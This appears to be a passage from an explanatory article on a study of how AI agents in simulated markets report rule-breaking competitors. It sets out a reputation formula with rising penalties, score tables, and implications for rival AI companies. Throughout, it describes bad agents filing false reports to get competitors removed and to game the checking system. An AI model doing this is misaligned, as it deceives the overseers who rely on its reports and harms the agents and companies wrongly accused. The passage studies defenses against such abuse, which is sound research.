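To fix this, the researchers first had a small language model check each report before any agent was removed. This helped in all twelve combinations of market and bad agent, but an agent could keep filing false reports without penalty. The researchers then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. That worked very well against agents ordered to abuse the system, but it also punished good agents for honest mistakes, and in one case it did worse than removing agents at random.

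The scheme that held up best keeps a reputation for each agent. The formula is

**reputation = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))**

where *v* is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check, *f* is the number that failed, and *k* sets how heavily false reports count. An agent with no history starts at 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Each time it reports a competitor, the system adds its reputation to the competitor's suspicion score. The small model investigates only when that score reaches 0.67, so one report from a newcomer is enough. If the report turns out to be false, the reporter stays in the market but has less influence next time.

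The sum 1 + 2 + … + *f* makes each false report more damaging than the last. Without it, an agent could protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones:

| Agent's record | True and false reports count equally | False reports count triple | Triple, and rising each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 true, 2 false | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

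In the last case, the agent would have to report a competitor ten times to trigger one investigation.

The researchers scored each scheme by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing everyone else. A score of 1 is what random removal would achieve, and higher is better. These are the scores against the agents with unrelated bad training:

| Scheme | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
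| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation, rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never scored below 1.77. In eight of them, rising penalties also needed less checking than a scheme that investigated every report. Ye and Steinhardt recommend them to a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

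#### What this means for rival companies

The simulations are much simpler than a real market. Half the agents were good and half were bad, and the researchers did not test attacks on the model that checked the reports. Agents could also see some of what their competitors did, such as their posts or catches, whereas intrusions are usually hidden. The study is better evidence of how a reporting system can fail than of how well the repaired version would work between companies.

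The failure seems likely to carry over, because AI companies that sell to the same customers resemble the marketing agents in that each gains if any competitor loses access to the market. Some false accusations would also be sincere. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. So an accusation from a rival's agent should lead only to an investigation, and a person or an arbitrator should see the accused company's logs before anyone imposes a penalty.

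Reputation should belong to the company that runs the agent, because a company can start a new agent in seconds. If each new agent began with a clean record, the company could make false reports without consequence. But the few leading AI companies might make only a handful of accusations a year, too few to show quickly which companies are reliable.

A company with a poor record may still be telling the truth when it accuses another. Under the repaired scheme, its complaint might go uninvestigated until other companies made the same one, but the victim of an intrusion is often the only one that knows about it. Whatever the accuser's record, an arbitrator should therefore investigate any accusation backed by strong evidence, such as a stolen credential that the accused company can check against its own records.
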